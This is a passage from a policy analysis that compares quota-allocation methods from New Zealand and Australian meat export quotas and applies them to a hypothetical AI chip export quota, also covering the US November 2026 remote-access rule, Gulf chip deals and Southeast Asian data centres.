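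Mönnich (2003), in *Tariff Rate Quotas*, found that fill rates for EU quotas were about 17 percentage points higher under historical allocation, and 18 points higher under first come, first served, than under licensing on demand. She used data on up to 87 quotas from 1995 to 2000. Reported fill rates stop at 100% even when firms wanted to import more, so she used a regression that allows for this ceiling. She also lacked figures for the size of each quota relative to its market, so she first compared the quotas' average fill rates, then used the differences she could not explain as a stand-in for the missing figures in a second regression on 428 yearly observations.

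Mönnich attributes the first result to firms' reluctance to cut imports when their future quota depends on them, even in a year when those imports earn little. She warned that a higher fill rate does not mean that the cheapest suppliers got the quota. Her evidence is also weaker than the total of 428 observations would normally imply, because the EU hardly ever changed a quota's method, so six years of data on one quota are worth little more than one year for comparing methods. When she compared averages for 79 quotas, the advantage of historical allocation was 18 points with a standard error of 8.5, which is only just significant. For first come, first served it was 11 points with a standard error of 13, which could easily be chance.

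A more serious problem is that governments choose the method to suit the product, as Skully pointed out in the chapter for the USDA Economic Research Service. Suppose a government divides its butter quota by past shares because butter sells at twice the world price and its dairies want the profits, but auctions its carrot quota because few firms care about carrots. The butter quota fills and the carrot quota doesn't, and swapping the methods might change neither result. High fill rates under historical allocation are therefore poor evidence that the method works. Mönnich's second step could not remove this bias, because she calculated her correction from the differences that remained after the regression had already attributed some of them to the method.

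*Global agricultural supply chains under tariff-rate quotas* (Hezarkhani, Arisian and Mansouri, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare licences with first come, first served in the same market. Importers with different costs each decide whether to ship one load before they know how many others will arrive. Licence holders pay the low tariff but need not ship. Under first come, first served, anyone may ship, but those who arrive after the quota is full pay the high tariff. Imports are never lower under first come, first served, and whenever they are higher, they exceed the quota. In this model, a queue therefore wouldn't fill a quota that licence holders had left partly unused.

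The earlier example shows how the excess arises. The quota is 100 units. Importing a unit costs 1.10 within the quota and 1.60 beyond it. Buyers want 150 units at a price of 1.10 but only 100 at 1.40. Licence holders would import exactly 100. If demand falls in a straight line between those two prices, importers who can't see the running total of imports will ship about 130 units. Each unit then has a 23% chance of arriving after the quota is full, so its expected cost is 1.215, just below the market price of 1.22.

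Chip exporters need a licence before they ship, so they couldn't overshoot a cap in this way. The model also assumes that licences go to the lowest-cost importers, so it excludes the poor allocations these rules are meant to correct. Hezarkhani and colleagues found that a well-designed mix of licences and open quota raises at least as much tariff revenue as either method alone. That gain depends on charging different tariffs on the two parts, so it doesn't help an authority that gives licences away.

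### Transfers

A New Zealand meat exporter can transfer all or part of its quota to another company with eligible meat. The two firms agree on terms and register the transfer with the Meat Board on a one-page form before a cut-off date. This lets quota move within the season to a firm that needs it, without officials having to judge which firm deserves it.

But the first holder keeps whatever the buyer pays, so firms still have a reason to seek quota they don't intend to use. Australia limits this incentive in its high-quality beef quotas for the EU and the UK. An exporter that has transferred more than 50% of its entitlement in any of the past three years gets no allocation. A holder of 1,000 tonnes that transfers 501 could therefore receive no allocation for three years. According to Castalia, the rule also discourages firms from creating subsidiaries that collect new-entrant quota and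 transfer it to the main exporter. A firm that has reached the limit could still get around it by shipping another company's beef under its own name for a fee.

New Zealand has no such limit, and some companies there regularly transferred at least half of their initial quota between 2010 and 2022. Some of these were consortia, which had to transfer their quota to the company that exported for them, so the figures overstate how many holders were simply selling their rights. The Board later removed the provision for consortia, according to the New Zealand Gazette (2024).

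For chips, the main difficulty is that a licence names a buyer whom the government has checked. Resale can still work if the authority replaces the licence instead of letting it change hands:

1. The seller names a buyer from the published list of screened firms and states the number of chips.
2. The authority checks that the buyer and its affiliates would stay within their ceiling.
3. It cancels that part of the seller's licence and issues a new one for the buyer's own site, with conditions on who may use the chips remotely.
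4. The chip maker ships only against the new licence.

If the seller has 2,000 chips to spare and the buyer has room for 1,500 under its ceiling, the authority approves 1,500, and the seller must find another buyer for the rest or return it. These checks could take days for a firm already on the list, but a sale to any other firm would have to wait for a full review. The seller should also share responsibility for what the buyer does with the quota. An earlier amendment to New Zealand's rules made a company that transferred quota liable for the penalty if the quota then went unused, which gave it a reason to choose its buyer carefully.

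This procedure covers only the right to buy chips. Selling chips already in a data centre would need new permission for the new owner and site. A firm can avoid the procedure by importing the chips itself and renting all of them to the company that would have bought the right, so the authority needs to treat a long lease of most of a firm's chips as a transfer.

### Return dates and reallocation

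A firm may leave quota unused because it cannot find a buyer or prefers to keep the quota from a competitor. A return date is a deadline by which it must hand back what it will not use, so that the authority can offer that quota to others. For New Zealand quotas that follow the calendar year, firms return quota by 1 October and the New Zealand Meat Board reallocates it by 15 October, according to its *Consultation re New Entrant Access provisions for WTO quotas* (2025).

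The new holder then has 11 weeks to get meat to the other side of the world by 31 December. Livestock numbers are also low and variable at that time of year. An earlier date would give new holders more time, but the original holders would know less about their own needs and would keep more quota as a precaution. China's September reallocation of grain quota had no clear effect, perhaps partly because it left new holders only three months. Australia reallocates its high-quality beef quotas on 15 February, four and a half months before the quota year ends.

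The authority must also decide who gets the returned quota. If New Zealand exporters ask for more than is available, the Board divides it in proportion to their initial allocations. An exporter that started with 20% of the quota can get 20% of the returned quota, while new entrants get only what established firms leave. Australia's high-quality beef rules let an entrant apply on 15 February for as much additional quota as it has already used that year, subject to a limit of 80 tonnes, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *High-quality beef and grain-fed beef quotas (EU and UK)*. This keeps returned quota from untested firms, but it holds back an entrant whose first large order comes late in the year.

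A chip authority can set the deadline for returning quota by counting back from the end of the quota period. If a new licence takes over half a year, as it did for Nvidia's H200s, and delivery takes another two months, quota returned after April can't be used by the end of December. If a screened firm can get a replacement licence within a month, the deadline can move to the end of September. A cap on the total compute a firm or country has installed may have no year-end, so it needs deadlines for each licence, such as a binding order within three months and delivery within nine.

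A firm can get around any return date by saying it will use its whole quota and deciding later. It earns nothing by returning quota, but if it keeps the quota, it can use or sell it if prices rise. The rule therefore needs a penalty for quota that a firm keeps past the date and doesn't use.

### What counts as using a chip

To penalise firms for unused quota, the authority has to define use. For meat, it can count a shipment as use, because an importer is unlikely to pay for meat and then leave it to rot. But chips can sit in a warehouse, as up to 600,000 reportedly did in Hong Kong in November 2026. If a firm with a licence for 1,000 chips receives 900, installs 700 and runs those half the time, its measured use depends on whether the authority counts chips received, chips installed or time running.

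| Measure of use | Fill rate | How to check it | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment | 90% | Customs and delivery records | Store the chips |
| Installation | 70% | Site visits, serial numbers and power readings | Switch the chips on but give them no work |
| Running time | 35% | Usage logs | Run pointless calculations |

Running time comes closest to what most governments care about, but it is cheap to fake. A server with eight B300s draws 14 kilowatts, so running one chip all year takes about 15,300 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,200, far less than the $30,000 a right may be worth. Usage logs can also reveal a firm's commercial plans, and a cloud operator needs some idle chips to meet sudden demand.

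Failure to install chips is probably the best basis for a penalty. A firm that has paid for chips, housed them and connected them to power has little reason to leave them idle, unless it mainly wants to keep them from a rival. That motive is most plausible for a large cloud operator, so the authority could also ask how many hours of computing time the operator has sold to customers outside its own group. Those sales are harder to fake, but the measure doesn't suit a developer that uses its chips to run its own service.

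### Penalties for unused quota

New Zealand reduces a firm's quota the following year by twice the amount it left unused, after a small tolerance. For sheepmeat and American beef, the tolerance is 0.5% of the firm's quota or 25 tonnes, whichever is higher. Australia's sheepmeat and goatmeat quotas for the EU and the UK have a looser rule. Exporters that use at least 90% of their allocation pay no penalty, and those that use less lose half of the unused amount the following year. For a firm with 10,000 tonnes, the two rules give these deductions:

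| Tonnes exported | New Zealand's deduction | Australia's deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 900 | 0 |
| 9,000 | 1,900 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 3,900 | 1,000 |

Australia also requires exporters to use 90% of their high-quality beef quota, measured after the deadline for transfers and returns. Australia has no separate penalty for a newer quota on beef exports to the UK. An exporter's initial allocation is the amount it shipped the year before, so it loses any quota it left unused.

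A strong penalty encourages firms to return quota on time, but it can also cause wasteful trade after the return date. If each unit of quota will be worth 0.30 next year, a New Zealand exporter loses 0.60 for every unit it leaves unused beyond the tolerance, so it would ship a unit at a loss of up to 0.60 to avoid the penalty. If firms expect demand to fall short of next year's quota, the deduction costs them almost nothing. The New Zealand Meat Board's *European Union (EU) High Quality Beef Quota Manual* (2026) lets the Board suspend its rules for any year when it believes the quota will not limit exports, so firms don't have to manage penalties that serve no purpose.

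Castalia thought New Zealand's penalties encouraged firms to transfer or return unused quota. But it had no period without penalties to compare against, and most of the quotas had gone unfilled for years.

A penalty for unused chip quota needs exceptions that a penalty for unused meat quota seldom needs. Tencent had a US licence for 75,000 Nvidia chips and had received about 10,000 by August 2026, mainly because the Chinese government was holding back imports. If Tencent had received no more by the end of the year, New Zealand's formula would have deducted 129,250 chips from its next allocation, more than the whole licence. New Zealand's beef rules let the Board adjust its share formula when an interruption to trade stops exporters from using their quota. A chip authority could similarly excuse delays caused by the importing country's government or the chip maker, if the buyer had paid for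 a firm order. The maker would have to confirm the delay, which leaves a loophole because it may willingly do this for a favoured customer.

Deductions from next year's quota also mean little to a developer that buys one large cluster and then nothing for 18 months, or to a start-up that may soon close. A deposit that the authority returns once the chips are installed would affect these firms too. The deposit would tie up money that a small firm needs, so the authority should collect it when granting the licence, not when the firm applies.

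### Reserves for new entrants

New Zealand sets aside up to 2% of its older meat quotas for new entrants, and 3.5% of the quotas under its UK trade agreement. Australia reserves 250 tonnes of high-quality beef for new entrants exporting to the EU and another 250 tonnes for those exporting to the UK, and each entrant can take up to 80 tonnes from each reserve. An Australian exporter can use these reserves for three years while it builds an export record, and then has to join the main allocation.

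When Castalia reviewed New Zealand's 2% reserve for new producers in 2023, the Board had allocated nothing from it since 2009. Castalia suggested that newcomers could easily get quota from established firms, which were no longer using all of theirs. Another possible reason was that meat processing had too much capacity and companies were merging, so few new ones were starting. The rules may also have put off applicants, since firms that only traded meat were ineligible and first-year applicants got quota based on estimated production. Castalia considered 2% sufficient, but 14 years without any use don't show how large the reserve should be when quota is scarce.

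The Board made entry easier from 2025. Any registered exporter without recent quota can now apply at any time of year, one shipment at a time. Each exporter can take up to 30% of the reserve, must prove within a month that it has used each certificate, and can't transfer the quota. These conditions make the reserve hard to hoard or resell.

Established exporters soon objected. Under the old rules, the Board found out at the start of the year how much newcomers wanted and gave the rest to existing holders. Now it had to keep the reserve open until October, which for American beef alone was 4,270 tonnes. The Board acknowledged that giving established firms earlier access would leave less for new entrants.

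From 2026 the New Zealand Meat Board may release up to 80% of the unused reserve to established firms halfway through the year, according to its *Outcomes of September 2025 consultation re New Entrant Access provisions* (2025). If no entrant has applied for the American beef reserve by July, established firms could receive 3,416 tonnes, leaving 854 in the reserve. An entrant that could have had 1,281 tonnes in June would then have to wait for the October returns to get that much, and established firms have priority in that round.

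The Board sent its proposals to more than 200 recipients and received 11 responses, only one of them from a company that wasn't taking part in the quota at the time. Firms that have not yet entered a trade rarely answer consultations about it, so an authority should expect the responses to favour releasing the reserve early.

Mönnich noted that a small reserve won't persuade newcomers to invest, while a large one gives established firms a reason to found subsidiaries that pose as newcomers. Too small a reserve is a greater danger for chips than for meat because a buyer may need many chips at once. Under New Zealand's percentages, a quota of 50,000 chips would have a reserve of 1,000, and each entrant could get 300. Those 300 would be of little use to a developer that needs 1,000 to train a model. A 10% reserve would provide 5,000 chips, enough for five such firms. If none had applied by the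 middle of the year, releasing 80% of the reserve would still leave 1,000 chips for one late entrant.

A chip authority also needs a stricter definition of a new entrant than New Zealand's, under which a cloud operator with a million chips abroad could qualify as new in a country where it has never held quota. A limit on the combined worldwide TPP of an applicant and its affiliates would keep the reserve for small firms. The limit would exclude large foreign operators, but one of them might bring more competition to the country than several small local firms, so the main part of the quota should remain open to them.

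### Limits on corporate groups

A company can escape most of these rules by splitting into related companies. It can sell quota to its own subsidiary, apply for the reserve through a new company, or hold the maximum under each name. Under an order from the Australian Government (2013), an exporter was not a new entrant to the EU beef quota if a related company had received quota in the previous three years. New Zealand also excludes an entrant if a related company, or a shareholder with at least 50% of its shares, has held general quota in the three years before it entered or during its time as an entrant.

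A shareholder with 49% can pass New Zealand's 50% test if the firms are not otherwise related. An established cloud operator could buy 49% of each of four start-ups, which could together take the whole reserve if each can take up to 30%. A 25% threshold, like the one in the EU's farm rules, would catch this. But a low threshold can also link competing start-ups that share an investor. The authority could let such firms show that they make their own decisions about buying chips and choosing customers.

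A firm can control computing power by leasing it as well as by owning it. Suppose an independent start-up gets 1,000 chips from the reserve and leases 900 of them to an established operator for three years. The start-up passes any test based on who owns its shares, but the operator has the use of most of its chips. The authority could count chips on a long lease towards the customer's limit as well as the owner's. That would hurt small cloud operators that need one large customer to get a bank loan, so it makes sense to exempt short leases and those that cover only a small part of the firm's chips.

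The limit must also cover everything a group holds, from any chip maker and by any route, including transfers, returned quota and the reserve. With a register organised by ultimate parent company, BIS would have seen Tencent's and ByteDance's double licences before approving them. Firms would have to report changes in ownership during the year, and a merged group that exceeded the limit would need time to sell or return the excess.

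A group limit, like the EU's 15% ceiling, can leave quota unused when few firms are eligible. The authority could lift the limit after the return date, but only for chips that no firm below the limit has requested.

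## Which developers reach emerging markets

A chip quota determines which firms receive hardware, but a hospital in Jakarta or a bank in São Paulo buys a service that runs on it. Before the hospital can buy that service, the licensed chips have to be installed in a data centre and often rented out, and a developer has to decide where to run its model. A limit on chips changes what the hospital can buy only if one of these steps has to happen in the hospital's country.

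### Four ways to serve a country

| How the developer serves the country | Who needs the right to import chips | Who can shut the developer out |
|---|---|---|
| From its own data centre there | The developer | The licensing authority or the chip maker |
| By renting there from an American cloud operator | The operator | The operator |
| By renting there from a local operator | The operator | The operator, or an authority that refuses the operator chips |
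| From a data centre abroad | Nobody in the country | The country's own government |

A developer needs its own quota right only if it owns a data centre in the country. A developer that rents computing capacity there relies on the data centre operator's right, and one that serves the country's users remotely needs chips elsewhere.

Developers can serve chatbot users in emerging markets from distant data centres. Jakarta is about 14,500 kilometres from Los Angeles, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a request and its answer take at least 145 milliseconds in transit. A chatbot user who waits several seconds for a reply will hardly notice. The delay matters more for a voice assistant, and a customer whose data must by law stay in the country may be unable to use the service. A tight quota in Indonesia would therefore leave most consumers with the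 same foreign chatbots as before. It would mainly affect banks, hospitals and ministries that have to keep their data in the country, and local developers, who would have to rent chips abroad.

A developer can also publish its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. The developer then needs no export right in the user's country, although whoever runs the model there needs chips. One server is often enough to run such a model. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, and a server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. A country with a small quota can therefore still run an open-weight model, but fewer people can use it at once.

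Chip controls affect developers of open-weight models mostly at the training stage. According to Hmaidi and Chang's *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, still relied on American chips in early 2025. But once a model's weights are public, its developer can reach users in Indonesia without owning or renting chips there.

### The rule of November 2026

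Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could generally rent American chips in a foreign data centre without a licence, because BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export regulations did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The rule in force since 19 November narrows that gap by restricting the chips according to where a data centre is and whom it serves.

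The restriction on customers applies to data centres anywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H200-class chips, or 27 servers with eight B300s each. Morrison Foerster note that BIS counts data centres that share work over a network together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across linked sites. The economist Garcia Herrero considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre (*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 2026).

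Operators that already supplied Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use. ByteDance could therefore still rent thousands of chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok users, but its cloud operator would need a licence if ByteDance used them to train a language model. An inspector would have to distinguish the two uses on the same hardware.

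The restriction on destinations requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exemption covers only this restriction, so an American operator in Malaysia that serves Chinese firms above the threshold still needs a licence.

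The rule sets no country quotas, so local operators are not competing for a fixed amount. But they cannot tell how much BIS will approve, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule's country caps would have let them see how much was left.

### How the exemption favours American firms

An American operator can install chips while a local competitor waits for a licence. Suppose each orders 1,000 B300s for Malaysia, and the local firm's licence takes six months, a little less than Nvidia's H200 licences for China took. If the American operator rents out its chips 70% of the time at the late-November US price of $7.19 an hour, it takes in about $22 million, or about a third of what the chips cost, before its competitor can start. The local firm hasn't paid for its chips yet, but it may be paying for an empty data hall, and customers who can't wait will have signed contracts elsewhere.

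Lenders widen the gap because a large American operator can build out of its own profits and so depends less on local banks. Banking executives quoted in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. They spoke on 13 November, before BIS had published the rule.

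Scarcity also gives Nvidia a reason to serve exempt customers first, because a sale to an American company in Malaysia carries no risk that BIS will refuse a licence. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments. If the suspension covers only firms that need licences, exempt firms will receive chips that would otherwise go to their competitors.

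The same advantage extends to chips already in the region, because the licence requirement covers transfers within a country. A Malaysian operator needs a licence to sell its B300s to another Malaysian firm, but not to an American one. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that Asian data centres have been looking for American buyers since the rule took effect, and this difference may be one reason.

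The exemption may benefit American developers as well as American operators. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers American end users as well as American recipients. A Malaysian operator may therefore be able to install chips without a licence if an American developer will use them, but not if the user is a Malaysian start-up. The operator would then have a reason to prefer the American tenant even if both offer the same rent.

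The new rule may be stricter for small local buyers than the one it replaced, because BIS has withdrawn several of the AI Diffusion Rule's exceptions, apparently including the one for small orders. If that exception is gone, a university in Thailand that wants to run an open-weight model must either get a licence for even a single server or rent from a firm that already has chips.

### Trusted operators under the AI Diffusion Rule

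The AI Diffusion Rule also favoured large American operators, but it put a ceiling on what they could install in each country.

| Operator building in Malaysia | AI Diffusion Rule, once vetted | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American | Up to 7% of its worldwide computing power | No licence and no ceiling, if the exporter reports |
| Japanese | Up to 7% of its worldwide computing power | Licence needed, no published ceiling |
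| Malaysian | Up to 5.06 billion TPP by 2027 | Licence needed, no published ceiling |

The old rule would have allowed a vetted local operator to install a large amount of computing power. An American operator would have needed the equivalent of about 4.6 million H200s worldwide to place as much in Malaysia under the 7% limit. But the local firm would still have had to pass the vetting and raise the money.

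The limits would also have affected which countries American operators chose. Under the 25% limit for the whole middle group, which Hmaidi and Chang put at about 120 countries, an operator that installed 7% in each of three large markets would have had 4% left for the rest. Small countries would probably have depended on ordinary licences or on services from abroad. Under the November rule, an American operator doesn't have to give up capacity in Brazil to build in Thailand.

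The two rules also treat foreign firms differently. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the Diffusion Rule as giving access to firms and countries that accepted security conditions. An operator that met the standard could earn a lasting status with a known allowance. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions no such status for local or allied operators in the five countries, so an operator there can't be sure that investing in better security will make its supply more reliable.

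Both rules give operators a reason to serve customers in a restricted country from a data centre in a less restricted one. The Diffusion Rule put ten European Union members in the unrestricted group and 17 in the group with quotas. Hmaidi and Chang pointed out that a cloud operator serving Austria might build in Germany instead. Under the November rule, an operator could serve Malaysian customers from the Philippines, which is not on BIS's list. This would be risky, because BIS can add countries at any time and a data centre takes years to pay for itself.

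### Chip agreements in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates obtained chips by negotiating with the US government. The draft Emirati agreement of May 2025 would have given American companies building in the country four chips for every one given to the local firm, G42. A developer that wanted to serve Emirati customers would most likely have rented chips from an American operator.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 GB300s each to two local firms, G42 and Humain. For G42, that is about a third of the 100,000 a year in the draft. But if each GB300 has the TPP of a B300, 35,000 of them total nearly 2 billion TPP, about two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire country. The approvals are weak evidence of how much computing power either firm has gained, because they only permit shipments, and the department's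 H200 licences for China showed how much deliveries can differ from what is permitted.

The terms went well beyond the buyers' security. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the Emirates accepted conditions that included removing Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. A draft BIS rule would have extended this approach to other countries by requiring matching investment for the largest projects, but the government withdrew it on 13 March 2026.

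This kind of negotiation favours governments with money to invest. Kenya or Bangladesh could accept the same inspections as the Emirates but could not offer nearly as much investment. An agreement also lets the buyer's government choose its national champion, so a smaller Emirati operator would first have to persuade its own government to include it.

### The American programme for complete AI packages

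The United States also promotes AI exports that bundle chips with models. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited American-led consortia to propose packages covering hardware, data storage, models, security and applications. They had 90 days from 1 April to apply. Fudan University describes two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium covers all of these layers and offers a standing package to any eligible country, while an on-demand consortium forms for a particular deal and supplies only the layers needed.

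The programme affects developers more directly than an export licence does, because each package includes a particular developer's models along with the chips. An operator that receives chips under a licence can offer its customers any model that runs on them. The buyer of a package can in principle add other models, but the included model is already installed and secured, and the supplier is responsible for it. A competing developer's model would have to be much better or cheaper to be worth the trouble of adding.

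For a ministry with few engineers, a complete package may be the quickest way to get a working service. Smaller American firms have a better chance of joining an on-demand consortium, because they don't need partners in every layer. Local developers could take part in such a deal too, for example by supplying an application in the national language that runs on an American company's model.

The Secretary of Commerce chooses the groups after consulting other departments. That makes the programme more open to lobbying than the November exemption, which covers any American company that meets its terms. A buyer could protect itself with a contract that requires the hardware to accept other developers' models and opens an agreed share of the capacity to local firms at the same price as the supplier's own services.

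### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

In early November, before BIS's rule, Nvidia told its cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business outside China. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) says that Nvidia's sales staff delivered the requirement verbally and that it applied only to new contracts. The report relied on five people familiar with the matter, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. A headline to Udinmwen's report quoted one reaction that the requirement would "definitely hurt business".

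By late November, some companies that sell Nvidia's chips had gone further. Two people told CNBC that these sellers would not supply a cloud operator that rented any of the resulting capacity to Chinese firms. The successive limits are easier to compare for a data centre with 10,000 B300s:

- Nvidia's terms would let it rent about 4,900 of them to Chinese firms, if revenue is proportional to chips.
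- BIS's rule lets it rent out about 214 without a licence.
- The sellers' terms would let it rent out none.

A seller has good reason to be stricter than the law. It earns the same from a chip no matter who rents it, but it could face penalties if a customer exceeded the threshold. As long as other buyers are waiting, it loses almost nothing by turning away an operator with Chinese customers. The exemption for recommender systems may therefore make little difference in practice, because a seller can refuse an operator with Chinese tenants even if those tenants plan to use the chips only for recommender systems.

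Unwritten terms are also hard to challenge, because an operator that a salesman turns away may not learn whether the problem was its customers, its size or a shortage of chips. If BIS had refused it, the operator could at least point to a published rule. A government that relies on private screening should therefore ask chip makers to publish their conditions and report how many buyers they refuse under each.

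### Who has entered Southeast Asia

Malaysia offers the best evidence on who has entered an emerging market. Approved investment in its data centres rose from 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021 to 95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Teoh. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. These sums cover planned data centres as well as finished ones. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that the country's 117 data centres have a combined maximum power demand of 23,500 megawatts. Teoh reports a capacity of 1,400 megawatts, about 6% of that. Much of the 23,500 megawatts is probably for sites that operators have yet to build or fill.

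Industry estimates in Teoh's report suggest that about half of the 1,400 megawatts serves the Chinese market. For Southeast Asia as a whole, Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of capacity at between 32% and 63%. The range may be wide partly because a data centre can have a Chinese owner, a Chinese tenant or both. Malaysian rules don't require operators to disclose their end users, so any estimate involves some guesswork.

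Chinese companies have mainly rented computing power in the region. Garcia Herrero says they dominate the rental market, although Yicai Global reports that Chinese internet companies have also been building data centres there for two years. American companies have more often owned their facilities. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) mentions a $15 billion Google project in Malaysia. The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore. Those totals cover all industries, so they are only a rough guide to investment in data centres.

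Local firms have mostly provided the buildings and power. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL, an Nvidia partner, runs data centres through its power company. That company lost an eighth of its market value in one week in November as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation over alleged chip diversion. A local operator can win quota and still depend on a few foreign tenants.

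These figures show who builds and rents data centres in Malaysia, but not whose models Malaysians use. A Chinese developer can train a model in Johor and sell it mostly in China, while a Malaysian uses a chatbot that runs in California. Use of open-weight models is even harder to count, because a company that runs a copy on its own server doesn't have to report it. High installed capacity is therefore poor evidence that a country's own users are well served. An authority that cares about those users should measure how much computing time operators sell to customers who use the service in that country.

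The November rule may help local developers at first. If Chinese tenants leave, operators will have to find others, and B300 rental prices outside China had already begun to fall in November. In the longer run, losing those tenants could mean fewer data centres. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Operators with a broad mix of customers should do better, but local developers will benefit only if those operators can still get chips.

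### The security case for American operators

BIS can supervise an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. The agency can demand records from the parent company, and US courts can fine the company or imprison its managers. A foreign operator may have nothing in the United States to lose except its future supply. The exemption also gives BIS staff fewer applications to review, so they can spend more time on the firms they know least.

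Conditions in Malaysia give this argument some support. The country does not require a licence to import AI chips, and it began requiring permits to re-export American ones only in July 2025. On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a significant risk that they would divert chips. Malaysia then told its data centres not to host or serve these companies. An exporter that relied only on Malaysian rules would have learned little about where its chips ended up.

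A company's nationality is only a rough guide to risk. US prosecutors have charged several senior employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, as Stan notes. The case concerns a manufacturer, not a cloud operator, and the charges may fail. But a licence requirement based on the location of the buyer's headquarters would not have singled out Supermicro.

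The government also has commercial aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), combines the aims of protecting sensitive technology and promoting the use of American products worldwide. Hmaidi and Chang saw the same two aims in the Diffusion Rule, and argued that Western allies wanted to limit China's military but did not all accept American dominance in AI as part of that effort. An exemption for American firms serves both aims, so it is hard to tell how much of the exemption is needed for security.

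### Objections from host governments and local firms

On 1 December, according to The Straits Times, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he would let the United States decide where American companies sent the chips they made in Malaysia. He would not accept similar limits on Chinese or other foreign investors. He was referring to chips leaving Malaysian factories, but BIS's November rule requires licences for chips arriving for data centres, so it is unclear how much of the rule he was accepting. Malaysia has little room to refuse it, because BIS has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter export controls.

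Other objections were more practical. Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply but asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for more guidance and support for companies. Large operators can hire American lawyers to interpret an unclear rule, but a small one may give up on the purchase. Experts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) warned of damage to the region's reputation, which would affect firms that had done nothing wrong.

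Fudan University's analysis objects on grounds of sovereignty. It argues that if American officials can inspect servers, read logs and demand customer lists, the host country doesn't fully control a data centre on its own soil, and the operator must choose between its customers' confidentiality and its supply of chips. The analysis covers the draft that the government withdrew in March, and some of the inspections it describes are its own predictions. But the November rule also requires data centres to investigate their customers' ownership, so the concern about confidentiality still applies.

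Favouring American operators still leaves a sovereignty problem. A ministry that rents compute from one depends on a foreign company that the US government could order to cut off the service. A local operator that already has its chips is harder to cut off, though it still needs Nvidia for replacements. Some governments will reasonably pay more for that independence, even if the American service is better.

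BIS could answer some of these objections without giving up its security aims by basing the exemption on how an operator behaves instead of where it is headquartered. Any operator in the five countries could qualify if it disclosed its owners and large customers, accepted inspections and posted a bond that it would lose if chips went missing. Few small operators could afford a large bond, so the amount would have to depend on the number of chips. Reserving part of the quota for new entrants would not solve this problem, because a start-up with a reserved share still can't import any chips until it gets a licence.

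## One quota allocated four ways: a worked example

Suppose a government lets firms export 100,000 AI chips of one model to one emerging market this year, and four firms have passed the security screening. The case and its numbers are invented, but the quota's size is realistic, since Perkins Coie put the AI Diffusion Rule's doubled country total at roughly 100,000 high-end chips.

| Firm | Chips needed | Value of each chip | Past share |
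|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large cloud operator | 60,000 | $4,000 | 60% |
| B, another cloud operator | 40,000 | $3,000 | 30% |
| C, a new developer | 30,000 | $9,000 | 0% |
| D, a local operator | 20,000 | $6,000 | 10% |

The value of a chip to a firm is what the firm expects to earn from it beyond the cost of buying, housing and running it. Each chip is worth the same to a firm until the firm has as many as it needs, and any more are worth nothing. Together the firms want 150,000 chips, which is 50,000 more than the quota allows.

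### The result under each method

| Method | A | B | C | D | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, A and B arrive first | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | $360 million |
| Past shares | 60,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 10,000 | $390 million |
| Equal cuts, honest requests | 40,000 | 26,667 | 20,000 | 13,333 | $500 million |
| Equal cuts, A and B double their requests | 48,000 | 32,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | $444 million |
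| Uniform-price auction, honest bids | 50,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 20,000 | $590 million |

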